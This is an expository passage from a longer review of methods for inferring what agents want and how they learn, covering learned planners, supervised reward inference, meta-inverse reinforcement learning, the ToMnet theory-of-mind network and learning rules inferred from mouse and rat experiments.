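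Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. The paper's explanation is that most of the agents were close to optimal, and only the method without known rewards started from an optimal planner. An observer could combine the two assumptions, but the experiments tested them separately.

Starting the planner from random weights produced a nearly worthless reward function, as expected from the reversed explanation. Yet this planner, together with its inferred rewards, predicted behavior best. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 69% of the agents' actions on average, compared with 61% for the planner that started near optimality. An observer who chose between the two by testing their predictions on new grids would therefore have picked the worse reward function.

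### The cost of an approximate planner

For the optimal agent, the exact planner recovered 98% of the maximum reward and the learned networks recovered 86–89%. The network's inaccuracy lowered the reward recovered by about ten percentage points even when there was no bias to learn. Part of the problem may have been that the network ran only ten rounds of calculation, which Shah thought were too few to represent optimal planning exactly.

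Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the planner. Their results support this for agents without noise. The exact planner had the wrong model of five of these six agents and still beat the learned networks by about nine points. But for the noisy agents, it scored only 48%, far below either learned network. It might have done much better with the right amount of noise built in, but the study did not test this.

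A high score is also fairly easy to get. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased agent reveals that square if it eventually settles there. Inferring how an agent trades one goal against another would be a harder test.

### Learning the reward directly

If the observer only wants the reward, it may not need a planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) starts from tasks with known rewards, as one of Shah and colleagues' methods does, but trains a network to predict reward directly from behavior. One part of the network condenses a set of trajectories into a list of numbers, and another uses this list to predict the reward of a given state. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions. The states with known rewards do not have to be ones the agent visited, so the observer can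 choose them to cover everything an assistant might later do.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough training tasks, the prediction approaches the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability given the behavior. An assistant that maximizes this average gets the highest expected reward possible given the behavior, because expected reward is linear in the reward function.

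Suppose that among past viewers who chose comedies on eight of their first ten evenings, 60% valued thrillers at +1 and comedies at −1, and 40% the reverse. For a new viewer with the same record, the method predicts values of +0.2 for thrillers and −0.2 for comedies, so the service recommends thrillers. The recommendation will be wrong for 40% of such viewers, but no other method could do better with the same information. Choosing comedies counts as evidence of a preference for thrillers here only because the past viewers' tastes were known.

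The theorem assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the best weights, and that new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training data. The agent can have any bias, and the observer does not need to know what it is, as long as the connection between goals and behavior stays the same.

Most of the experiments used a simulated robot arm. The observer normally trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. A second program then learned to act on the inferred reward. It scored 1 for being at the goal throughout and 0 for getting no closer than at the start. In one test, the arm was supposed to move an object to a target, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching toward the target without touching the object. The program scored 0.82 with the inferred rewards and 0.90 with the true rewards, while three methods that imitate the demonstrations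 scored zero or less.

In a harder set of demonstrations, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. The table shows how the results depended on the number of known rewards.

| Training data | Reaching a point | Moving an object |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labeled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labeled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labeled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
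| True reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most failures occurred where the labeled states left gaps. The inferred reward could then be too high in some unfamiliar state, and the second program learned to go to that state instead of the goal.

Schwarzer and colleagues also reran the grid experiment with a version of their method that takes a whole policy as input. They trained it on 5,000 tasks with known rewards and checked it on 2,000 more. It came close to the maximum score for all twelve agents and matched or beat the network planner that Shah and colleagues had trained on known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it did better because it doesn't approximate the planner and then invert the approximation. If so, the inaccuracy that weakened the 2019 results came from the method used, not from the inference problem.

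This solves only half of the 2019 problem. The method requires known rewards, and a few may not be enough. It also does not describe the agent's biases, so it cannot predict what the agent would do in a different kind of world. All of its known rewards came from simulators, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave estimated rewards to future work.

### Where known rewards could come from

The simplest source of known rewards is an instruction. A researcher who asks a volunteer to steer a cursor to a corner can treat reaching the corner as the goal. Sometimes common sense is enough. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a driving study that estimated drivers' skill using the fact that nobody wants to hit obstacles. From either source, the researcher learns what the person is aiming for but not how much they care about speed, effort or looking competent.

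Payments give each outcome a dollar value, but as Xie's experiment showed, a $4 payoff need not be worth four times as much to someone as a $1 payoff. Filan described a remedy from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximizes expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, however they value the prize. But this relies on people treating probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases that Shah and colleagues want to learn.

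Payments also have to matter more to the volunteer than anything else. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) paid online volunteers £7.50 an hour plus bonuses that averaged £0.80 on most tasks. A volunteer could reasonably have cared more about finishing quickly.

The number of tasks is another obstacle. Even the smallest robot experiment used 80 tasks with known rewards, and the grid experiments used thousands. One person can't realistically complete thousands of laboratory tasks. An observer could combine data from many volunteers, but would then have to assume that they all share one planner.

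### Do biases carry over?

Known rewards usually come from laboratory tasks, but observers want to infer what people value in films, diets or careers. The method is useful only if people have the same biases in both settings. Shah and colleagues call their assumption strong, because people probably plan in similar ways across variations of one task but may use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

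There is direct evidence that people's learning rates differ between tasks. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.22 in a task of matching butterflies to flowers, 0.77 in a task where the better of two boxes changed without warning, and 0.07 in a task of matching pictures to buttons. Eckstein and colleagues also could not predict a person's learning rate in one task from their rate in another, though the noise in people's choices was partly consistent across tasks.

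An observer who assumes that α is the same across tasks could greatly underestimate how much a person cares about a reward. In the two-armed bandit from earlier, the first reward changes the log-odds of repeating a choice by α·βv. Suppose the observer takes α = 0.77 from the box task and applies it to the butterfly task, where α is 0.22. To explain the same response, the observer must infer a βv that is 3.5 times too small.

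Pike and colleagues gave 548 people five tasks and retested 115 of them two weeks later. Most parameters were fairly stable, with an average reliability of 0.64 by the study's best estimate, so they seem to measure something real about how a person does a particular task. But parameters with similar meanings were mostly unrelated between tasks. The exceptions again involved choice noise, and the strongest of these correlations was about 0.35 after allowing for measurement error. The study provides less evidence about learning rates, because only two tasks had them and one of those gave unreliable estimates. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* reports a correlation of 0.47 between two learning tasks for sensitivity to positive feedback, a noise-related measure.

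Attitudes to risk are no more consistent. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference and found an average correlation of 0.17 across all measures and 0.20 between behavioral tasks. Measures from the same area of life agreed better, and differences in reliability explained almost none of the variation. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, also found little consistency in 1,279 people's answers to questions designed to reveal 13 biases. Participants in *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* even discounted future losses at a different rate from future gains.

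Simple biases carry over more consistently between similar tasks. Treviño, Castiello and colleagues (2021) found in *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* that people's tendencies to favor one option recurred across days and tasks. This fits the restriction to "sufficiently similar" worlds, but it gives little support for assuming that a person's bias in a paid bandit task also applies to their diet.

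However, people may still use one planner across tasks even if their parameters differ between them. A high learning rate makes sense when the better box keeps changing, and a low one when it stays the same, so the planner may be a more general rule that sets the learning rate to suit the task. To learn this rule instead of a single learning rate, an observer would need known rewards in tasks that change at different speeds.

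### Sharing a learning rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning an agent's suboptimality assumes that its policy stays fixed. If the agent is learning, the observer has to assume instead that its learning rule is the same in every task. A reversed rule with reversed rewards would again fit the behavior in every task, and one known reward would rule out this reversed pair, provided that the agent responds to that reward.

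Known rewards could also help separate choice noise from the size of the reward. Suppose an agent learns in one task with a prize that the observer values at 1, and the observer infers β = 4 from its choices. In another task, where the prize has an unknown value v, the choices give only the product βv = 2. The second prize is worth 0.5 if β is the same in both tasks, but 1 if β has fallen to 2. Choice noise is partly stable in people, so this is a reasonable way to get rough estimates, but not precise ones.

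A learner's starting estimates are unlikely to be the same from task to task, because it carries over experience from earlier tasks. A viewer who found good thrillers on one streaming service may expect to find them on the next. By Wiewiora's theorem, such expectations can produce the same behavior as a different reward function.

Starting from an optimal agent is also less straightforward when the agent is learning. A world and a reward function determine the best policy, apart from ties. But the best way to learn also depends on the agent's prior beliefs, so the observer would have to choose those beliefs before simulating an optimal learner.

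Supervised reward inference avoids this choice, and its theorem does not require the policy to stay fixed. The method could cover learners if the training records came from agents at the same stage of learning as the new agent. But the network in the experiments treats an agent's trajectories as an unordered set, so it would miss changes from one trajectory to the next unless the observer joined them into one long record.

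The observer can also assume that the goal is fixed and the planner varies, since a learner often keeps the same goal while its skill changes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar with people who demonstrate a task to a robot. It assumes one reward function but fits separate rationality parameters to the initial demonstrations and to later ones that the robot requests, because people attend to different features in each.

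A learner is a beginner at each task only once. After it has practiced, the observer cannot have it repeat its first attempts to check an estimate, and it may start a new task with new expectations. To see many first attempts at the same task, the observer has to watch many learners.

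## Learning from many agents: meta-inverse reinforcement learning and machine theory of mind

A film service that has followed thousands of viewers can estimate roughly what viewers like and how they respond to a film they enjoyed or disliked. It can use these estimates to interpret a new viewer's first few choices, assuming that the new viewer comes from the population it has already studied.

### A prior over goals and learning rules

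Let P(R, L) be the share of the population with reward function R and learning rule L. After seeing a new agent's record D, the observer updates this prior by Bayes' rule:

P(R, L | D) ∝ P(D | R, L)·P(R, L).

The prior covers goals and learning rules jointly because the two may be correlated. For example, people who care a lot about films may also try more genres before settling on one.

With such a prior, an observer can choose between explanations that fit the record equally well, such as the two film viewers with opposite tastes and opposite learning rules. Suppose 95% of the population returns to a genre after a good evening, 5% does the reverse, and both groups are equally likely to prefer either genre. The service can then be 95% confident that a viewer who keeps repeating thrillers has more good evenings with them.

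But the service cannot get the 95% figure from behavior alone. Reversing both the tastes and the learning rule of every viewer would leave their behavior unchanged, so watching a million viewers resolves this ambiguity no better than watching one.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, place a prior over pairs of reward function and policy. Their general model lets a policy depend on everything the agent has seen and done, so it could describe learners, but their calculations assume agents with fixed policies. In one version, each agent is Boltzmann-rational with its own β, and the observer estimates how β varies across the population. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. β must be positive, which excludes the reversed planner.

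Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the Boltzmann formula "rather awkward and hard to justify", so their other version replaces it with a prior on how close the agent is to optimal. Suppose the observer knows a viewer's policy, believes its regret exceeds ε with probability exp(−ε), and is considering three reward functions, under which the regret would be 0, 0.5 and 2. For each possible limit on regret, the observer divides its belief equally among the reward functions that keep the policy's regret within that limit. Averaging over the limits gives the three candidates probabilities of 67%, 28% and 5%. However, a reward function of zero everywhere gives every policy a regret of 0, so if we added it to the list, it would be as probable as the first candidate.

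### Sharing rewards across tasks

Meta-learning means using many related tasks to get better at learning new ones. In meta-inverse reinforcement learning (meta-IRL), the observer learns what the reward functions of many tasks have in common, so that it can infer a new task's reward function from a few demonstrations.

In *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, Li and Burdick (2017) give each demonstrator a baseline reward function and assume that each task changes it as little as possible. They tried the method on six patients with spinal cord injuries, who sat on a force sensor and shifted their weight in directions chosen by a physician. The correlation between the inferred reward and the ideal one for each instruction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. The method may have been inaccurate, but a patient may also have wanted to follow an instruction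 and been unable to. Because Li and Burdick set β by hand, their model could account for poor control only as an unusual reward.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pull the rewards of all tasks toward their average. If θᵢ is the list of reward weights for task i and θ̄ is the average list, the observer chooses θᵢ to maximize

log P(demonstrations | θᵢ) − (λ/2)·‖θᵢ − θ̄‖².

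The penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centered on θ̄, and a larger λ makes the prior narrower. Suppose viewers on average value thrillers at 1 more than comedies, and a new Boltzmann-rational viewer with β = 1 picks a comedy on the first evening. Without the penalty, the best-fitting preference for comedies would be infinitely strong. With λ = 1, the estimate is that the viewer still values thrillers at 0.40 more, but with λ = 0.1, the estimate is that the viewer values comedies at 1.24 more. After one choice, whether the service recommends a thriller or a comedy therefore depends on λ, which reflects the assumed similarity between viewers.

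Gleave and Habryka tested this method in a 9 × 9 grid with three reward functions that were the same for dirt, grass and lava but differed for gold and silver. The observer saw 1,000 trajectories for each of two reward functions and only a few for the third. Two trajectories from the third were enough to find a nearly optimal policy in all five runs, while ordinary IRL needed at least 50 even in its best run. The prior alone was not enough, because the method failed on two of the three reward functions when it had no trajectories from the third task. A strict prior (λ = 1) and a loose one (λ = 0.01) both gave less consistent results than λ = 0.1.

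When the reward function is a neural network, similar weights can produce very different rewards, so averaging the weights makes less sense. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for a good starting point. From initial weights θ, the observer takes a step that improves the fit to a few demonstrations of a task:

φ = θ − α·∇L_train(θ),

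where L is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations and α is here the size of the step. It then tests the adjusted weights φ on other demonstrations of the same task, and chooses the θ that minimizes the total of L_test(φ) over all the training tasks. The shared starting point acts as a prior because a few steps can reach only reward functions near it.

In one experiment, an agent in a simulated house had to walk to an object or carry it somewhere. Xu and colleagues trained the observer on 1,004 tasks and gave it five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows the success rate of a policy that was optimal for the inferred reward.

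| Starting point for the reward function | Walking, familiar houses | Carrying, familiar houses | Walking, new houses | Carrying, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Best average fit to earlier tasks | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| Learned for quick adjustment | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| The same, before any demonstrations | 35.3% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 4.3% |

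Earlier tasks helped only when the observer had trained to adjust to new ones. Fitting a single reward function to all the earlier tasks gave a worse starting point than random weights, perhaps because the result was a compromise that suited none of them.

### Inferring which task the agent has

The methods above must know which demonstrations belong to the same task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, drop this requirement by adding a hidden variable m, which might represent the location of the agent's goal. One network, q(m | τ), infers m from a trajectory τ, and another gives the reward f(s, a, m). The observer trains both to maximize

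−E[KL(p_expert(τ | m) ‖ p_f(τ | m))] + E[log q(m | τ)].

The first term is highest when the trajectories that f implies match the expert's. The second is higher when the observer can recover m from trajectories that f generates. Without this second term, f could be the same for every m and fit an average of all the tasks.

Yu and colleagues gave the observer one demonstration of each new task and then, in some tests, changed the environment. They moved the barrier in a maze to the other side, and they shortened and disabled two legs of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

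| | Maze | Maze, barrier moved | Ant | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from an imitation method | −7.7 | −29.4 | 872 | −51 |
| Policy learned along with the reward | −7.4 | −28.9 | 846 | −47 |
| New policy trained on the inferred reward | – | −9.0 | – | 153 |
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 | 969 | 331 |

In the familiar environments, the imitator did about as well as the method that inferred a reward. In the changed ones, both copied policies failed, and only a policy trained on the inferred reward came close to the goal. Unlike the copied policies, that policy could practice in the changed environment, but practice alone does not explain the difference. New policies that Yu and colleagues trained on the signal the imitation method used to tell experts from copies scored only −29.7 and −39.

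### A prior over rewards only

These methods learn a prior over R but not over L. Gleave and Habryka, Xu and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all assume that the demonstrators maximize reward plus entropy and have finished learning. Their simulated demonstrators nearly fit this description, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the methods would perform if these assumptions were wrong. Later work has kept similar assumptions. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes each task's demonstrations from an expert policy, and *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the hidden-variable method to large groups of agents whose behavior is already optimal.

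If the agents are still learning, this kind of prior can make the observer's errors worse. An observer who assumes that the film viewer has finished learning after a single thriller infers a gap of 0.5 between the Q-values of staying and leaving, instead of 1.5. A service that makes this mistake with thousands of viewers at the same stage will estimate the population's average gap at 0.5, and each additional viewer will make that estimate more confident. The prior will then pull the service's estimates for experienced viewers toward this wrong average.

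An observer can also make the opposite assumption, that the agents share a goal and differ in skill. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), every demonstrator's behavior is a mixture of the same optimal and suboptimal components, in proportions set by an unknown expertise level between 0 and 1. This suits a group of people practicing the same task. But swapping the two components and replacing each expertise level α with 1 − α gives the same mixtures, so the observer needs some other basis for deciding which component is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses several imperfect demonstrators, and studies which reward functions are compatible with their behavior without requiring any demonstrator to be optimal.

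### ToMnet: learning to predict agents

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for people's ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer called ToMnet that learns to model agents without a formula for how they plan. It consists of three neural networks:

- The character network f reads each of the agent's past episodes τⱼ separately. The sum of its outputs, e_char = Σ f(τⱼ), is a list of numbers that summarizes the agent.
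- The mental-state network g reads the current episode so far, together with e_char, and produces a second summary, e_mental.
- The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state to predict the agent's next action, which object it will take and which squares it will visit.

All three networks are trained together to assign high probability to the agents' observed behavior. The trained weights encode a prior over the population of agents, and the two summaries act as the posterior for a single agent.

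Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents that moved at random in an 11 × 11 grid. Each agent had fixed probabilities for its five actions, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Agents with α = 0.01 nearly always repeat one action, while those with α = 3 are much more erratic. After seeing an agent act once, the ideal predictor expects it to repeat that action with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), which is 96% for α = 0.01 and 25% for α = 3. ToMnet came close to these predictions when it had trained on 1,000 agents with the same α.

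The next agents planned their routes perfectly. Each grid contained four objects, of which an agent usually valued only one, and every move carried a penalty of 0.01. From a single episode, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would seek in a new grid. In a variation, 20% of the agents had a penalty of 0.5 per move and so generally took the nearest object. If an agent made a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again, but if the agent took the nearest one, the prediction was less certain. This uncertainty is reasonable because the object valued by an agent with the smaller penalty is the nearest of the four about a quarter of the time, so the probability that an agent that takes the nearest object has the larger penalty is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%.

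The agents in the third population were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some could not see the maze but had a memory, some saw a 5 × 5 area but had no memory, and some had both. Within each group, agents preferred different objects. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. The table shows the typical probability ToMnet gave to the action a test agent took, calculated from its average losses. Random guessing would give 20%.

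| Information available to ToMnet | Probability given to the true action |
|---|---|
| Current state only | 33% |
| Current state and past episodes | 42% |
| Current state and current episode so far | 38% |
| All three | 48% |
| All three, but with another agent's past episodes | 18% |

The full version reached 49% on the agents it had trained on, so it did almost as well on new agents of familiar kinds. The last row is more worrying, because the model did worse with a wrong estimate of an agent's character than with no estimate.

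### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test theory of mind with the Sally–Anne task. A child watches Sally leave an object in one place, sees someone move it while Sally is away, and has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must keep track of what Sally believes as well as where the object is.

In the grid version, an agent with a 5 × 5 field of view saw its favorite object, walked away to reach a subgoal and then had to return. When it got to the subgoal, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see swaps within two squares, which made it much less likely to turn back toward the old location, but swaps farther away didn't change its behavior. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted this difference. Its predicted boundary was less sharp than the real one, and it slightly overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

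ToMnet made similar predictions even when it had never seen a swap during training, so it could not have memorized how agents react to them. This does not show that ToMnet represented beliefs, because a network that had learned only that agents respond to nearby objects would make much the same predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues also caution against crediting the result to any special feature of their network.

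Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from behavior. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to hold false beliefs. But this training required access to the agents' reports, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt the method would scale to the real world, where people reveal their beliefs much less freely.

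### Meeting an unfamiliar kind of agent

ToMnet's accuracy depends on whether it is tested on the kinds of agent it was trained on. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed this by training it on one kind of random agent and testing it on another. The table gives the error, calculated from their model, that an ideal Bayesian observer with each prior would make after seeing one move. The error is the KL divergence between the agent's true probabilities and the predicted ones.

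| Prior learned from | Error on predictable agents (α = 0.01) | Error on erratic agents (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable agents | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Erratic agents | 1.3 | 0.12 |

An error of 2.0 means that the observer typically assigns the agent's actions about a seventh of their true probability. After an erratic agent steps left once, the observer assigns a 96% probability to another step left, although such agents repeat a move only 25% of the time. Training on a mixture of both kinds of agent solved the problem, but only because the mixture included the kind that ToMnet was later tested on.

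Learned models of agents can also do poorly in new situations. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark inspired by research on infants, compares an extended ToMnet with a model that has planning, objects and physics built in. The second model generalized better to new arrangements of familiar scenes and to new types of scene. A hand-written planner is therefore not always a weakness, though the one in this test suited the agents it had to explain.

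### Equal predictions from different goals

ToMnet is trained only to make correct predictions, so it does not have to separate what an agent wants from what the agent can do. Rabinowitz and colleagues could discern no structure in its summaries of the trained agents until they limited how much information the summaries could hold. Two dimensions then encoded the agent's type, and two others encoded its favorite object. The population made this separation easy because it contained every combination of type and favorite. Even so, blind agents had favorites that their behavior did not reveal, and for them ToMnet relied on its prior.

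Two learners can also behave the same way in every familiar task and still want different things. Suppose a film service puts a "popular" badge on all its thrillers and none of its comedies. One viewer enjoys thrillers and learns from enjoyment, so watching a thriller moves the viewer's estimate for thrillers halfway toward 1, and watching a comedy moves the estimate for comedies halfway toward 0. A second viewer enjoys comedies more but learns from the badge, moving a genre's estimate halfway toward 1 after a film with a badge and halfway toward 0 after a film without one. Both start with estimates of zero and have β = 2. Their choice probabilities match every evening, including while they are learning, and both end up choosing thrillers 88% of the time.

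Now the service moves the badge to its comedies.

| After the badge moves | Learns from enjoyment | Learns from the badge |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 88% thrillers | 88% thrillers |
| After one more film of each genre | 88% | 50% |
| After two more of each | 88% | 27% |
| After three more of each | 88% | 18% |

Nothing in the old service's data would train an observer to give these viewers different summaries, however many viewers it saw. Its predictions would be perfect until the badge moved, but its recommendations would have been wrong for the second viewer from the beginning, because that viewer would have enjoyed comedies more. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' maze, the imitator's mistake became visible only when the barrier moved. Training data could include tasks where the badge doesn't coincide with the genre, but the observer's designers would first have to recognize that the badge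 might matter.

### Agents that are still learning

Rabinowitz and colleagues assume that an agent carries nothing over from one episode to the next. Agents with a memory find out where things are during an episode, but they start the next one with the same policy. Even if agents did learn across episodes, ToMnet could not easily use the evidence, because it adds up its outputs for past episodes and so discards their order, just as ordinary IRL ignores the order of choices. *ToMCAT* (2025), which adapts ToMnet for teams of agents, averages over past trajectories, which also discards their order.

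Some recent research does study observers of learners, but the observers are people or hand-written models. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched reinforcement-learning agents and described how they thought the agents were learning. Their answers covered the agents' goals, knowledge, decisions and learning mechanisms. People evidently try to solve the joint problem without being told to, but they may not solve it well. According to the study, their own assumptions can distort what they infer, and they may see deliberate strategy where there is none.

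*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a game in which an observer must find out which wizard holds an amulet. It can ask the wizards itself or first watch other agents, some expert and some novice. A naive observer ignores novices and assumes that the first wizard of the right color that an expert approaches has the amulet. A more sophisticated observer infers each agent's goal and beliefs, and keeps watching as long as it expects to learn something. This observer can also learn from novices. With four possible wizards, a novice's first choice is right only a quarter of the time, but if the novice then moves on to another wizard, the observer can rule out the first. An observer who mistook the novice for an expert would instead conclude that the first wizard had the amulet.

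To train a network for this task, researchers would have to give it each agent's complete learning history, in order, and teach it to predict what the agent does next. Even then, the network could confuse the viewer who responds to enjoyment with the one who responds to the badge. To train it to report each agent's goal and learning rule as well, researchers would need agents whose goals and learning rules they already know.

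### Where known goals could come from

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines machine theory of mind in two stages. A learning process f takes a class of agents A and returns a model m = f(A). The model takes a description of the environment e and returns a set of "insights" o = m(e), which may include the agent's next decision, its intention or its emotional state. The class can be as broad as all drivers or as narrow as one familiar person. Both f and m can change over time, so the definition allows an observer to keep learning about an agent that is itself still learning.

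The definition counts both predictions and mental states as insights, so two models that predict all the same future actions but attribute different desires to the agent would both satisfy it. Cuzzolin argues that in all realistic settings, "true" information about people's mental states is unavailable for training and may not exist.

Simulated agents avoid this difficulty because their designers choose the goals. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, the simulated kitchen supplies labels such as the intention to pick up an onion. Simulations also make it easy to produce a lot of data. ToMnet's main experiments used two million training batches of 16 examples each, far more than any study of people with known goals could provide. But a prior learned from simulated agents transfers to people only if people resemble those agents, and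 ToMnet's errors on unfamiliar agents show how serious a mismatch can be.

The observer might instead use itself as its first example. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine without evidence about an agent should simulate the agent using its own thinking, as children seem to do. Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that our partial access to our own mental states, though biased and noisy, might be enough to learn from. A person watching another person then has one example, themselves, whose goals they know. This approach is less promising for a machine that learns very differently from the people it observes.

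The observer can also ask people what they want. Cuzzolin recommends this when several desires could explain the same behavior, and considers it badly underused. With accurate answers, the observer would roughly know the goals of some members of the population.

Excluding the reversed explanation alone does not require many such people. Suppose a service knows the tastes of 30 randomly chosen viewers, and all 30 return to a genre after a good evening. The service can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the population does the reverse. Estimating how learning rates, habits and starting expectations vary with people's goals would take many more viewers. They must also be typical of the population, and people who volunteer their tastes or take part in paid laboratory tasks may not be. Animal experiments come closer to providing a population with known goals, because an experimenter can work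 with thirsty mice and reward them with water.

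## Learning rules inferred from animals and people

An experimenter who rewards thirsty mice with water knows part of their goal in advance. This makes it much easier to infer the goal and the learning rule together, and it rules out the explanation that the mice dislike water and learn to repeat choices whose outcomes they dislike. The experimenter also decides which choices earn water, records every outcome, and can use animals new to the task, whose choices start out near chance.

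Researchers usually assume that a correct choice is worth 1 to the animal and an error 0, which leaves only the learning rule to infer. The assumption is plausible for a thirsty mouse at the start of a session, but less so once the mouse has drunk a lot or if it finds one of the required movements easier than the other.

Much of the data comes from the International Brain Laboratory (IBL), whose member laboratories train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to report the side, receiving water if it is correct. The pattern's contrast varies, so some trials are easy and others very hard.

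### Splitting each change into learning and noise

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, describe a mouse at any moment by two weights. If s is the contrast of the pattern, positive on the right and negative on the left, then

P(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁·s))).

The weight w₀ is the mouse's bias toward turning right. The weight w₁ is its sensitivity to the pattern, and it starts near zero and grows with training. After each trial, each weight changes by an amount set by a learning rule, plus random noise. The observer uses the mouse's choices to infer the weights on every trial, the learning rates, and the amount of noise.

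The main candidate rules are versions of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded choices more likely. It changes a weight by

α·(r − b)·d·(1 − p)·x.

Here r is 1 after a correct choice and 0 after an error, p is the probability of the choice the mouse made, and d is 1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn. The input x is 1 for the bias and s for the sensitivity. The rule subtracts a constant baseline b from every reward.

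An example shows what the baseline does. A mouse with no bias and w₁ = 1 sees a pattern of 50% contrast on the right. It turns right, which is correct, 62% of the time. The table gives the change in w₁ as a multiple of α.

| Baseline | After a correct choice | After an error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | −0.16 | 0.12 |

With a baseline of zero, the mouse learns nothing from errors. With a negative baseline, an error makes it less sensitive to the pattern and so more likely to err again. But it still improves on average, because the baseline's effects on correct and wrong choices cancel out, leaving the average change the same in every row.

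Ashwood and colleagues first recovered the learning rates and noise of a simulated mouse from its choices. They then fitted 78,000 trials from 13 IBL mice. For most of the mice, separate learning rates for bias and sensitivity fit considerably better than a shared rate or no learning at all. When the model also included baselines, the bias had the higher learning rate in every mouse. The baselines were often negative. Some were above 1, which means the mouse became less likely to repeat a correct choice.

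Ashwood and colleagues measure how much of a change is due to learning by calculating the share of its squared length that lies along the direction of the learning rule's update. This share averaged 30% for REINFORCE with one learning rate and no baseline, and 92% for the version with separate learning rates and baselines.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because, with two weights, changes in random directions would score 50% on average. The observer also has to infer the weights, and it assumes that they tend to follow the rule, so a more flexible rule can pull the inferred weights toward its own predictions. In Ashwood and colleagues' simulations, the observer reliably separated learning from noise only when it had the right rule. A separate comparison, which penalizes models for extra parameters, also favored baselines for more mice than the alternatives, but the best rule varied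 considerably from mouse to mouse. One of those alternatives moves the weights toward the correct answer after every trial, whatever the mouse chose.

The results were similar for 19 rats that had to judge which of two tones was louder. REINFORCE with baselines again explained most of the changes. The model of the rats' behavior has three weights, so random changes would score only 33%.

### A learning rule without a formula

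*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) keeps the formula for choices but replaces the learning rule with a neural network. The network takes the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the outcome, and returns the change in the weights. A second version adds memory, so the change can also depend on earlier trials. In Giles and Chan's notation, the observer assumes F, the function that turns the agent's parameters into choices, and learns L, the learning rule, from the data.

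This network learns how outcomes change a mouse's choices without being given a reward function, so it describes the combined effect of what the mouse wants and how the mouse learns.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated animals. It recovered the main features of REINFORCE, such as smaller weight changes when weights are high and no learning after errors. Its accuracy improved as they added animals. It also recovered a rule that treats correct choices and errors alike. When the simulated rule depended on the last several trials, only the network with a memory detected that dependence.

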